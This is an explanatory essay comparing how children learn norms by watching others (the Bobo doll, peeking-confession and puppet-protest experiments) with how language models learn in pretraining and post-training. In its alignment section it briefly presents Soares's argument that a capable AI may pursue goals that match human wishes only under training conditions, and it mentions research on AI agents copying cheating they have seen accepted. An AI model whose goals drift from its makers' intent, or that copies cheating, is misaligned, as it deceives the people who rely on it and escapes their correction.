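# Learning morals by observation in childhood, and its likeness to the pretraining of language models

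## What does it mean to compare a childhood with the training of a language model?

Observational learning is learning from what other people do, without acting or being rewarded oneself. Developmental psychologists have studied it in children for more than sixty years. Children seem to learn norms this way, among other things. Norms are the rules about what people in a group should or should not do. For example, a child who has never tried to take food from a stranger's plate can still know that one should not do it.

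Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken an interest in how children learn morals by observation, too. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn in more than one way. They first learn to predict a huge amount of text that people wrote for one another. Later, people or other programs judge the model's own answers and train it to favour the better ones. People who compare training a model to raising a child usually have this later step in mind. The writers interested in observation think this leaves out most of a childhood, because children learn so much about right and wrong by watching and listening.

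### Two siblings and a toy truck

At a playgroup, a three-year-old girl grabs a toy truck from another child. Her father scolds her and makes her give it back. Her five-year-old brother watches from the other side of the rug without touching anything.

The girl gets direct feedback: praise, correction, reward or punishment that a learner receives for the learner's own act. Her brother gets none. He may still come away knowing that grabbing earns a scolding, that his father minds about it, and that a toy in somebody's hands is for the moment theirs. (He may also come away with a good technique for grabbing trucks. Anyone who watches a punishment usually gets to watch the offence as well.)

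The boy can also learn something by observation when the wrongdoer isn't present, such as when his mother complains on the phone about a colleague who takes credit for other people's work, or when a fox in a picture book steals a cheese and loses its friends. In both cases, nobody is evaluating anything the boy did.

A simple example shows why the distinction might matter. If a playgroup has ten children, each public scolding gives one child direct feedback and lets up to nine others observe. The numbers are only illustrative, since some of the nine won't be paying attention and plenty of scolding happens in private. But a child who lives among other people will have many chances to see them act, and to hear what others think of it, for each time the child is the one in trouble.

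### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in stages, and the comparison with childhood turns on what the model learns from at each stage.

Pretraining is the first stage and the largest. The model works through a vast body of mostly human text, and at every point it has to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

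L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Here p(token | preceding tokens) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and Σ adds up the results over all the tokens in the text. Suppose the text reads "She grabbed the truck, so her father made her give it back". If the model gives "back" a probability of 0.8 after reading as far as "give it", that token adds about 0.22 to the loss. If the model gives it a probability of only 0.01, it adds about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the loss on such text slightly smaller.

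Making L small means making the training text as probable as possible under the model, whatever the text contains. Predicting a story in which the girl keeps the truck lowers L just as much as predicting one in which she doesn't. Korbak, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that training text contains falsehoods, offensive language and buggy code, so the goal of pretraining differs from what people want in an assistant.

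Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model as a mixture of personas. A persona is the character whose words a model is producing in a given context, and with the right prompt, a base model can take on the persona of almost any author in its training text.

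Many developers then add midtraining, a smaller stage that applies the same loss to documents they have picked for a purpose, such as mathematics, computer code, or stories about an AI that behaves well.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations where somebody asks a question and an assistant gives a good answer. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* notes that the structure of this stage resembles that of pretraining, because the model still adjusts its weights to predict text better, only on different text. This matters for the comparison with childhood because it means that post-training is not all direct feedback. A model learning from example conversations is still learning from what somebody else said, before anyone has graded its own answers.

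That grading begins with preference fine-tuning. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, people or other models pick the best one, and training makes answers of that kind more probable. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict the human choices, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The online textbook RLHF Book explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that people can easily judge many things for which they could never write an exact rule. It gives the example of a backflip, where most people can pick the better of two but hardly anybody could supply the formula.

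The scoring model, or reward model, is usually a pretrained language model, so the stages are not fully separate. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit biases in their values from the language models they are built on. These biases persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data.

The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. In the classical set-up, described in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a learner in state s_t takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). Training adjusts the learner to maximize the total reward over the sequence of steps, typically giving later rewards less weight.

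The reward total is computed from the learner's own actions, whereas the pretraining loss L measures how well the model predicts text that other people wrote. The girl with the truck is in something like the position of the rewarded learner, and her brother is in something like the position of the model in pretraining.

### Why the comparison matters

The interest in children comes from a dispute about generalization, which means carrying what one learned in training over to situations unlike it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that a model's abilities will generalize further than its good values. On this view, many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons have a common logical structure, so a system that keeps improving tends to become generally competent. Soares sees no comparably strong force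 pushing its aims towards the ones its makers intended. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, but their human descendants eat because they enjoy food, and they invented condoms once they were clever enough to reason about reproduction. Soares expects a "sharp left turn" of this sort once an AI can work well far outside the domains of its training. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, he predicts that AI will easily tell what people want but will care about things that match it only under the narrow conditions of training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that the bias of neural networks towards simplicity helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting in line with human values.

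Critics reply that children are a better analogy. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the inference from evolution, and Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, look instead at how a person acquires values within a single lifetime. The idea is that most children grow up to share, more or less, the values of the people around them, and keep those values as they become far more capable. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) argues the reverse of Soares's claim. Millidge argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and gives the example of young children, who know very well what they want, even in situations new to them, long before they can get it. (This example concerns children's wishes, and extending it to their morals takes a further step.) Millidge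 also thinks that a model learning to predict text needs almost no extra training to understand human values, because people discuss them so much.

### The argument in steps

How far children help the critics depends on what made the children turn out decent. If their parents' corrections did it, then the matching part of a model's training is preference fine-tuning, a comparatively small adjustment near the end. If watching and listening did most of it, the match is with the stage that comes first and uses the most material. The case for the second possibility runs as follows:

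1. Children get little direct feedback on moral matters, compared with everything they see and hear.
2. They acquire the norms of the people around them all the same.
3. The usual comparison matches childhood with preference fine-tuning.
4. Most of a child's moral input is observed: what other people do, what they say to each other, and stories.
5. Observation corresponds to pretraining, in which a model learns from material that others produced.
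6. So the usual comparison miscounts the input. It sets a whole childhood beside a stage of training that resembles only a small part of one.

None of the writers discussed here sets out all six steps. The steps come from people who disagree with each other about much else, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

The claim that children get little direct moral feedback has the thinnest support in this literature. Aydin and colleagues come close to it when they remark in passing that children may become decent human beings without anyone explicitly telling them the rules, and without being able to recite them. They give no figures, and their remark is about explicit instruction, whereas a parent can scold a child without stating a rule. Millidge writes in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that most parents do try to instruct their children in some set of values, and that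 people usually get plenty of direct and indirect reinforcement for displaying the right ones. The "little" in the first step should therefore mean little in proportion to what children observe, as with the one culprit and nine onlookers at the playgroup, and that proportion would still need to be measured.

The comparison also depends on what counts as feedback. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI of Pope and Turner's theory, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. If this happens often enough, it leaves what Pope and Turner call a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in the right context. A friend's smile at one's joke is direct feedback, even though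 the friend wasn't trying to teach anything. Counting only an adult's deliberate corrections of a child would miss all feedback of this kind.

There is less disagreement that children nevertheless end up with the norms of their group. In their essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose write that most people absorb the values of their culture pretty well and are reasonably pro-social. They add that many people are selfish when they can get away with it, and that children often do the opposite of what their parents tell them just to be rebellious. Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes this passage in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* and accepts the outcome, but attributes it mostly to innate drives.

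The same essay contains a mixed version of the usual comparison. Pope and Belrose write that parents provide role models for children to imitate, along with rewards and punishments that suit the children's innate drives, and that AI developers themselves take the place of the innate reward system. Cruder versions circulate in online discussions of AI safety, where people speak of parents as giving their toddlers RLHF. The comparison is attractive because in both cases somebody looks at what the learner did and approves or disapproves.

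Millidge is the clearest source for the view that most moral input is observed. Millidge argues that people acquire values mainly "via mimesis", or imitation, from the culture around them. Much of that culture reaches them as language, and Millidge considers this data much the same as the text a language model trains on.

Pope gave the fullest statement of the link between observation and pretraining in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. The brain constantly predicts the sights and sounds that are about to reach it, and a language model in pretraining constantly predicts text. Pope thinks most of the cognition in both comes from this prediction, with "a little bit of RL on top" (reinforcement learning) to direct it. But Pope and Turner can't be counted as supporters of the whole argument. In shard theory, reinforcement forms values, so a child who only predicted what other people would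 do next would lack something essential to forming them.

Aydin and colleagues accept the comparison but draw a different conclusion. Pretraining exposes a model to conversations, debates and advice columns, but the model never takes part in them, and they believe that empathy, trust and reciprocity come from taking part in social life, not from watching it. They would therefore rewrite the training text from the point of view of a single "I", who might read *Moby Dick* or talk with a grandfather about kindness. Byrnes has a more basic doubt about the comparison, on the grounds that people imitate others because they want to, whereas a pretrained model outputs its prediction of what comes next.

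The conclusion is about the amount and kind of input, and it leaves open how much each kind matters. One scolding from a father might affect a three-year-old more than a month of overheard conversation. Someone could likewise accept that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's moral material and still hold that preference fine-tuning determines what the model does with it. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* argues against this view. Its example is a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. That expectation about text is not yet a goal, but it can turn into goal-seeking behaviour if the model has tools to act with.

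Developers who think of childhood as a long course of correction will work on better feedback for the finished model, while those who accept the argument will pay more attention to what the model reads beforehand, as Aydin and colleagues do. Korbak and colleagues combined the two approaches by bringing human preferences into pretraining itself. Pope welcomed the method as a step closer to how the brain learns, arguing that a person's reward circuits supervise learning throughout life.

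## Do children learn what is allowed by watching others rewarded or punished?

The boy at the edge of the rug watched his father scold his sister for grabbing a truck. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have run experiments on children in roughly his position, to find out what they take from such a scene and whether it changes what they do next. The best known are by Albert Bandura of Stanford University, and most of them involve an adult attacking an inflatable doll. (Psychologists call the person whom the child watches a "model", which has nothing to do with language models.)

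### The Bobo doll

In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested 36 boys and 36 girls from a university nursery school, aged from three to nearly six. Each child sat in one corner of a room making pictures. For a third of the children, an adult in the opposite corner spent about a minute on a construction set and then attacked a five-foot inflatable "Bobo" doll for the rest of the ten minutes. Another third saw an adult who played quietly and ignored the doll, and the remaining third saw no adult. Of the children who saw an adult, half watched a man and half watched a woman. The researchers used ratings from a teacher and the experimenter to match the three groups on how aggressive the children already were at nursery school.

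Many children will punch a doll like this without encouragement, so the adult added acts that a child would be unlikely to invent. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it on the head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it round the room, shouting "Pow" and "Sock him in the nose". Nobody rewarded or punished the adult or told the child to watch, and the child had no chance to join in.

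The experimenter then took the child to a room away from the main nursery building. To make every child slightly cross, she first offered some very attractive toys, then took them away after about two minutes and said she was saving them for other children. The child spent the next 20 minutes with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns and plenty of peaceful toys, while observers behind a one-way mirror recorded what happened in every five-second interval. These are the average numbers of copied acts per child:

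| What the child had seen | Physical, girls | Physical, boys | Verbal, girls | Verbal, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive woman | 5.5 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| Aggressive man | 7.2 | 25.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 |
| Calm woman | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Calm man | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No adult | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Each figure in the first four rows comes from only six children, so the differences between the man and the woman are only suggestive. The main result is much firmer, because 22 of the 24 children who had seen the attack performed some of the adult's peculiar acts, and children in the other groups rarely did. About a third of the 24 also repeated the adult's harmless remarks about the doll, which no child in the other groups did.

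The children also had opinions about what they had seen. Bandura and colleagues recorded one boy's complaint about the woman: "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies." Other children admired the man, and one wanted to "sock like Al". Nobody in the experiment had given them a rule about who may hit things. They had brought it with them. (Whether children can work out a rule from conduct that nobody rewards, punishes or explains is a separate matter.)

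### Three endings to the same film

The 1961 experiment involved no reward or punishment, so it couldn't show what a child learns from seeing one. Bandura, Ross and Ross began to study this in a 1963 experiment with 80 nursery-school children and a televised scene. *A test of the "contiguity" and "generalized imitation" theories of social modeling* (Adams, 1971) reports that the children who saw aggression rewarded were more aggressive afterwards than those who saw it punished. This is an example of vicarious reinforcement, a change in an observer's behaviour caused by seeing someone else rewarded or punished. But a child who copies less after seeing a punishment might have learned less from the scene, or might have learned just as much and be holding back.

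Bandura's experiment of 1965 was designed to tell these apart. It used 33 boys and 33 girls and a film of an adult who attacked a Bobo doll with unusual acts and phrases. The film had three endings, and each child saw one of them:

- In the first, another adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion" and handed over sweets.
- In the second, the other adult told the attacker off and hit him.
- In the third, nothing happened to the attacker.

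Each child then played alone for ten minutes in a room like the one in the film. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP), reports that children copied less if they had seen the attacker punished than if they had seen him rewarded or seen nothing happen to him. The drop was especially large among girls. Adams reports that children who saw the reward copied more than those who saw no consequence, while other summaries report little difference between these two groups. In all the accounts, the children who saw the punishment copied least.

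In the second part of the experiment, the researchers offered every child stickers and juice for each of the attacker's acts the child could copy. Boys and girls both copied more, whichever film they had seen, and the differences between the three groups disappeared.

A reward offered after the film can't teach children what they failed to learn from watching it. So if the children who saw the punishment could reproduce as much as the others, they must have learned about as much and held back during free play. This is Bandura's distinction between acquisition (learning a behaviour) and performance (producing it). A textbook from Macmillan compares the result to Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, in which rats that had wandered round a maze without food showed how well they knew it once there was food at the end.

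With about 22 children to a film, equal scores could hide a modest difference in learning. The second test also removed the threat of punishment when it added the reward, because an adult who offers a child juice for hitting a doll makes it fairly clear that hitting it is now allowed. It is therefore hard to tell which change led the children to copy the behaviour, but in either case they had already learned it.

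The same goes for the boy at the playgroup, whose sister's scolding may stop him from grabbing trucks without making him forget how. (Researchers have recently used a similar design to see whether AI agents copy cheating that they have seen accepted.)

### Does watching depend on earlier rewards?

Adams found a similar pattern using a different method, with 36 kindergarten children in Omaha. The children first played a game with coloured lights. Half of them received marbles, trinkets and praise for switching on the light that matched the experimenter's, and the other half got nothing for doing so. All of them then watched a man on television attack a Bobo doll, with no consequences for him. In eight minutes of free play, the children who had been rewarded for matching the experimenter copied the man more than the others did. When the experimenter came back and offered juice and pictures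 for each of the man's acts they could show, the difference was no longer significant.

The result bears on how separate observational learning is from direct feedback. Two psychologists of the period, Donald Baer and James Sherman, held that adults reward children for copying so often that copying becomes rewarding in itself. On this theory, a child who imitates a stranger without expecting a reward does so because of years of direct feedback for imitating other people. Ten rewarded rounds of a game with lights were enough to make Adams's children copy more, as the theory predicts. Bandura and his colleagues had assumed something similar in 1961, when they wrote that children would have learned the habit of imitation from earlier rewards.

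Bandura objected that reward can't explain how a child learns a particular act without ever performing it. This objection seems right, and it is compatible with the rival theory, because direct feedback could explain why children copy people at all, while observation explains what they copy. Adams concluded that the results supported both theories.

A child's own experience can also outweigh what the child sees. In an experiment with 48 preschoolers, children did not follow a demonstrator whose choices earned rewards if those rewards contradicted what they had found when choosing for themselves. The two kinds of learning also mix within families. Bandura and colleagues mention earlier research on highly aggressive boys, whose parents punished them for aggression towards the parents but encouraged it towards people outside the home. Studying only what those boys saw at home would have missed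 what they learned from being punished and encouraged themselves.

### What an onlooker needs, and what a consequence adds

Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, divides observational learning into four processes. The first is attention. A child learns little from an event without noticing its important features, and the company a child keeps determines what there is to notice. Bandura gives the example of delinquent gangs and Quaker groups, whose members have rather different opportunities to learn aggression. The second is retention, which Bandura thought relied partly on images and partly on words. Someone who watches another person walk through a maze will remember the route better as a series of lefts and rights than as a picture.

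The third process is reproduction. A young child may have learned exactly how to drive by watching from the back seat, but still be too short to reach the controls. The last process is motivation, since people don't do everything they know how to do.

Reward and punishment most obviously affect motivation, but Bandura argues that they also affect the earlier processes by which children learn. Children who expect an act to be rewarded watch it more closely and rehearse it more in their minds. He claims that reward helps observational learning but isn't necessary for it. As evidence, he cites children who watched a televised demonstration in a darkened room, with nothing to distract them. They copied it equally well whether or not they had been promised a reward beforehand.

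A child can learn from seeing an act that it is possible and how to do it. Seeing it rewarded is evidence that the act brings some benefit, and seeing it punished is evidence that somebody forbids it, at least in that place and while that person is watching. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* illustrates this with four-year-old Ellie, whose older sister is scolded for playing with their mother's make-up. Ellie thinks about doing the same and decides against it.

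The absence of a consequence can be informative too. Bandura and colleagues suggested that a child who sees an adult act aggressively learns that aggression is permitted, which weakens the child's restraint. This would explain why children copied so freely in 1965 after a film in which nothing happened to the attacker. On this reading, if ten children see a father do nothing when a child grabs a truck, all ten learn that grabbing is allowed. But the data don't rule out another explanation, which is that the children may simply have enjoyed the film and had no reason to hold back.

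A child may avoid doing what others were punished for without having learned that it is wrong. Ellie avoids the make-up because she doesn't want to be scolded. She might also have concluded that one shouldn't use other people's things, which would be a norm, but her behaviour doesn't show it. Experiments on hitting dolls can't show whether children learn norms this way, because there isn't much wrong with hitting a doll.

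### Owning up to cheating

Lying about having cheated is a better test case, since most parents do regard it as wrong. In the usual experiment, an adult asks a child to guess what a hidden toy is, perhaps from its sound, forbids peeking and leaves the room. Many children peek. When the adult comes back and asks whether they did, those who peeked can confess or lie.

Ma and colleagues (2018) played this game with five- and six-year-olds, some of whom first saw a classmate confess to peeking. According to *The Impact of Peer Observational Learning on Honesty Following a Transgression* (Sliman and Noell, 2025), the classmate's confession made no difference if it had no consequences. If the classmate received praise and a prize for confessing, children who saw this were more likely to confess themselves. In a second experiment, praise alone was enough.

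Sliman and Noell cite an odds ratio of 7.89 from Ma and colleagues' research, so seeing the rewarded confession multiplied the odds of confessing by nearly eight. For example, if one child in four would otherwise have confessed, an effect of this size would raise that to nearly three in four.

This differs from the doll experiment, where children copied many acts that had brought the adult no reward. The likely reason is that hitting a doll is fun, whereas confessing is unpleasant and may get the child into trouble. The children in the guessing game also had nothing new to learn, because five-year-olds already know how to say "yes, I peeked". They only had to be willing to say it, and the praise gave them some idea of how the adult would respond.

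Sliman and Noell tried to get the same effect with a video. They recruited 87 children aged four to seven from schools in Virginia, 51 of whom peeked. Just before the adult asked the question, each child watched a clip of under 30 seconds. In one version, a child admitted cheating at tic-tac-toe, and an adult praised the child for telling the truth. In the other, the two only talked about the rules of the game. Eight of the 27 peekers who saw the praise confessed (29.6%), as did seven of the 24 who didn't see it (29.2%).

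If the effect had been as large as in the earlier research, about 21 of the 27 would have confessed. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.29 to 3.27, so the data are hard to reconcile with an eightfold effect from this video but compatible with a threefold one. Sliman and Noell offer several explanations: the child in the clip was a stranger on a screen, the game was not the one the viewers had just played, and the exchange may have been too short or subtle for them to follow.

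The use of a screen can't be the whole explanation, because the children in Bandura's 1965 study also watched a film. But their film showed the same doll they were about to encounter, and it taught them something new. Sliman and Noell similarly note that most evidence that children learn from videos concerns skills, and that changing a child's willingness to do something familiar is a different task. So the effect of praise on confession may be real but limited to situations where the child can easily see how the lesson applies. Testing this would require comparing a live classmate with a filmed one in the same game.

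Two further findings suggest that the praise works by showing children what people approve of. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Messaging about descriptive and injunctive norms can promote honesty in young children*, studied 568 Chinese children aged three to six without using a rewarded classmate. They told some of them either that other children usually confess or that most other children approve of confessing. Both messages made children who had cheated more likely to admit it. In a version with stories, covered by Medical Xpress (2024), children confessed most often after hearing about both a confession and the praise that followed.

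Children can also learn dishonesty by observation. In *Follow the liar* (Hays and Carver, 2014), an adult lied to half of the children before the game began. School-aged children who had been lied to peeked more and lied more than those who had not. Preschoolers behaved the same either way, possibly because they hadn't realized that the adult was lying. If so, they failed at the first of Bandura's four processes, and young children may be protected from some bad examples because they don't understand them.

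### Giving things away

Researchers have also studied whether children become more generous by watching generous people. In a typical experiment, a child watches an adult play a game and either give some of the winnings to charity or keep everything. The child then plays the same game and wins tokens or prizes.

In some versions of these experiments, the adult also preaches about giving, and may or may not act accordingly. James Bryan and Nancy Walbek ran one in 1970 and found that the adult's actions influenced how much the children gave, while the adult's words mainly influenced what the children said to others about giving. So a child who watched an adult preach charity but keep the winnings was liable to do the same. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a child can learn to state a norm separately from learning to follow it.

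In a similar experiment that J. Philippe Rushton reported in 1975, the adult's behavior still affected how much the children gave when they were tested again two months later. This answers the objection that children in such studies only repeat what they saw a few minutes earlier, although two months is a short part of childhood. The objection does apply to the 1961 doll experiment and the research on confession, where children were tested almost immediately.

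*Prosocial modeling* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2020) is the largest summary of this research. It combines 88 studies with 25,354 participants and finds that seeing somebody behave helpfully has a moderate effect on how helpful people are. It covers helping in general, so it doesn't measure how strongly a three-year-old responds to a generous parent. Still, it is much better evidence than any single experiment with a few dozen children. UT Austin titled its own account of the research *Cooperation Can Be Contagious Particularly When People See the Benefit for Others*. That benefit would be a different kind of consequence from praise or sweets, because it goes to the person who gets the help.

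### Was it only play?

The most common objection to the doll experiments is that the children were playing. Bobo dolls are made for children to hit, they bounce back up, and nobody gets hurt. The doll's novelty also seems to have mattered. Work reported in 1990 found that children who had never come across such a doll before were up to five times as likely to copy the attack as children who had.

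The results from 1961 partly support the objection. Bandura and colleagues counted ordinary punches separately from the adult's more inventive acts, and found no reliable difference between the groups in ordinary punches. Boys who had seen no adult punched the doll 15.7 times on average, and girls 11.7 times, so most of them evidently didn't need to be shown how. The aggressive adult clearly changed how children attacked the doll and what they said while doing it. Children who had seen the attack also showed more hostility of other kinds than those who had seen the calm adult, but none of it was directed at a person. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that children learn new behaviour by watching, but weak evidence that watching violence makes them violent.

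Richard Tremblay, a Canadian psychologist who followed large groups of children from infancy, found that physical aggression is most frequent in the toddler years and then declines in most children. Toddlers hit, bite and push before they have had much chance to learn how by watching others, so researchers need to explain why they stop. If Tremblay is right, children mostly have to learn restraint, and the famous doll experiments addressed the wrong question by explaining how children learn aggression.

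That makes the less famous half of the results more important. In 1965, children held back after seeing somebody else punished, although they knew what to do. In 1961, watching a calm adult may have had a similar effect without any punishment. Girls who had watched one used the mallet aggressively 0.5 times on average, compared with 13.1 times for girls who had seen no adult. Children who had watched a calm adult also spent more than twice as long sitting quietly as those who had watched an aggressive one. But the calm man seemed to quieten children more than the calm woman did, and boys who had watched her used the mallet somewhat more than boys who had seen no adult. The researchers warned that differences between such small groups can arise by chance.

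The experiments show that children can learn to hold back by seeing someone else punished. That restraint can be conditional, and in the 1965 experiment it gave way when children were offered stickers and juice. The experiments don't show that observation is the main reason toddlers stop hitting each other. Growing self-control, the ability to ask for a truck in words, and many direct scoldings presumably help too.

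## Do children infer rules from conduct that nobody rewards, punishes or explains?

Most of what adults do in front of a child has no visible consequence. A father wipes his feet at the door, puts the bread knife back in its drawer and waits his turn at the bakery, and nobody praises him, scolds him or explains any of it. A child who watches might learn only that he does these things, or that people generally do. The child might also infer a norm, that people are supposed to do them.

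Copying alone doesn't show that a child has inferred a rule. A toddler who wipes his feet on the mat may simply enjoy doing it, just as the children who copied an attack on a Bobo doll may have enjoyed hitting it. Psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig therefore looked at whether children object when somebody else does the thing differently. Children who correct a stranger over something that doesn't affect them seem to think the rule applies to other people as well.

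### A puppet called Max

*The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German daycare centres. An adult showed each child a board with a gutter at one end, used a wooden bat to push a block into the gutter, and called this "daxing". The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. After the child's turn, a hand puppet called Max said he was going to dax and tipped the board.

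In the control version, the adult presented both methods as equally good and gave neither a name. Max then said only that he was going to show the child something, and tipped the board exactly as before. A child who merely disliked tipping should have objected in both versions.

Both the two-year-olds and the three-year-olds protested more when tipping was a mistake. The three-year-olds often used the language of rules, as in "It does not go like this!", while the two-year-olds mainly gave commands such as "Take the stick!"

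In a second experiment, 24 more three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks. Max then said either that he would join the game or that he would rather build, and in both cases he used the blocks to build something. The children protested much more if he had said he would join the game. They seem to have understood that the rules of a game apply only to the people playing it.

These children had plenty of help, though. The adult had named the game and, in the first experiment, pointed out the mistake. Max had also said he would do one thing and then done another, and a child might object to that without thinking there was a rule.

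### A stranger at the next table

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested 64 children who had just turned three or were about to. No adult named the action, called anything a mistake or said how it should be done. Max said only "Now I have that" before using the objects in his own way, so he didn't contradict anything he had said.

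For half of the children, the adult sat at their table, used their name and looked at them several times during the demonstration. The other half saw a stranger working at a separate table, who took some objects out of a box, muttered to himself and never looked at anyone. In each half, the adult either handled the objects confidently, as if he had done this many times, or shrugged and behaved as if he had never seen them before ("Huh, what's that?"). He performed the same action without difficulty each time.

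The table gives the number of children who protested against Max at least once in four tasks:

| | Adult seemed to know the objects | Adult seemed to be improvising |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Stranger ignored the child | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

On average, the children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had been confident, and in 1.13 when he had been improvising. Whether he had addressed them made no measurable difference. This was unexpected under natural pedagogy, a theory by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely that children treat what they see as generally valid when an adult signals, for instance by eye contact, that it is meant for them.

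The adult's manner affected how often children protested, even when they had copied the action. When Schmidt and colleagues looked only at the tasks in which a child had copied the action completely, the children protested 70% of the time after a confident demonstration and 42% of the time after an improvised one. So although children copied the confident adult more, the difference in protest wasn't only a matter of their objecting to anybody who played differently from themselves. On the 20 occasions when a child hadn't copied the action at all, the children almost never protested. Perhaps children only enforce what they have taken up themselves, or perhaps some of them weren't paying attention.

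Teaching can still add something. Butler et al. (2015) found that three-year-olds protested with or without a teaching demonstration, but kept protesting for longer after one. Wording also matters. In *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, Li (2022) describes an experiment in which children aged three and a half helped to set up a tea party. They followed another person's choices more often when she presented them as what "we always use" than when she said she felt like using them that day. Schmidt et al. report that even 18-month-olds corrected a puppet more if an adult had stressed that this was how "we" do it.

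### Rules about rubbish

Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, used junk, which, unlike toys in a box, doesn't look designed for a purpose. A stranger pulled things out of a rubbish bag and did something pointless with them, such as pushing a broken snail shell slightly forward with a piece of wood. Three-year-olds who happened to see this copied it, and protested when somebody later did something else with the shell. They didn't treat the action as a rule if the stranger had marked it as an accident.

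The researchers called the children "promiscuous normativists", meaning that they see norms almost everywhere. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, suggest that this helps children learn many customs quickly but also leads them to infer some norms that don't exist. In experiments they describe, children heard about an invented group called Hibbles, most of whom wore red, and inferred that a new Hibble should wear red too.

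Disagreement, like accidental action, limits how readily young children infer rules. In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy review, three-year-olds enforced a new game rule if everyone present had agreed to it, but let deviations pass if anyone had dissented, even when a 90% majority had agreed.

It is less clear how much the protests prove. Before the main tasks in the 2008 and 2011 experiments, the children watched Max fail at simple jobs, such as trying to draw with the wrong end of a pencil. This warm-up was meant to show them that Max makes mistakes and that they could step in, but it may have made them more critical of whatever he did next. Schmidt and colleagues accept that this might explain why about half of the children protested even after an improvised demonstration. Shyness also matters, since the children who corrected Max during the warm-up tended to protest more later.

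In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) asked children to make up their own way of playing with a toy, then had a new puppet play with it differently. The 128 five-year-olds protested at similar rates whether they had invented the game with others or had invented and played it alone. The 64 three-year-olds also enforced their own rules, though less often. A child who invents a game alone can't have inferred its rules from anybody's conduct, so a protest doesn't show that a child has detected a custom of the group. Children may treat almost any established way of using a toy as the right way. However, this wouldn't explain why children in the 2011 experiment protested twice as much after watching a confident adult as after watching an improvising one, so the way the adult behaved did influence them.

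### Steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions that plainly achieve nothing. For example, if an adult taps a box with a stick before opening the lid and taking out a toy, many preschoolers will tap the box as well. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Children may wrongly assume that the tap helps, or they may see that it doesn't but think it is part of the proper way to do things, like singing before cutting a birthday cake.

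Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Children watched somebody produce an effect using both useful and useless steps, in a demonstration that emphasized either the method or the goal. The useless steps were equally useless in both cases, so a child who was confused about causes should have copied them regardless. A child who saw a convention should have considered them essential mainly when the demonstration emphasized the method, and should then have minded if a puppet left them out.

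Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude from the later research that most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Children leave out the useless step when the aim is to be efficient, and they object when somebody else gets the result without it in a setting where the method seemed to matter. Rakoczy helped develop this explanation, so he is not a neutral judge of it. If this explanation is right, the child can tell that the tap doesn't help open the box but copies it as part of how the thing is done, which makes over-imitation another case of learning norms by observation.

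### How examples can rule something out

In the experiment with the stranger, the children saw one way of using some items and objected to another, though nobody had shown them what not to do. A statistical idea called the size principle partly explains how examples of what people do could teach anyone what they mustn't do.

Suppose that a learner sees n examples and assumes that each is a random draw from the cases that a rule covers. If rule h covers |h| equally likely kinds of case, and all the examples fit it, then

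P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

If any example doesn't fit the rule, the probability of the examples under that rule is zero. A rule that covers fewer cases gives each of them a higher probability, so each example that fits both a narrower and a broader rule makes the narrower one more probable relative to the broader one.

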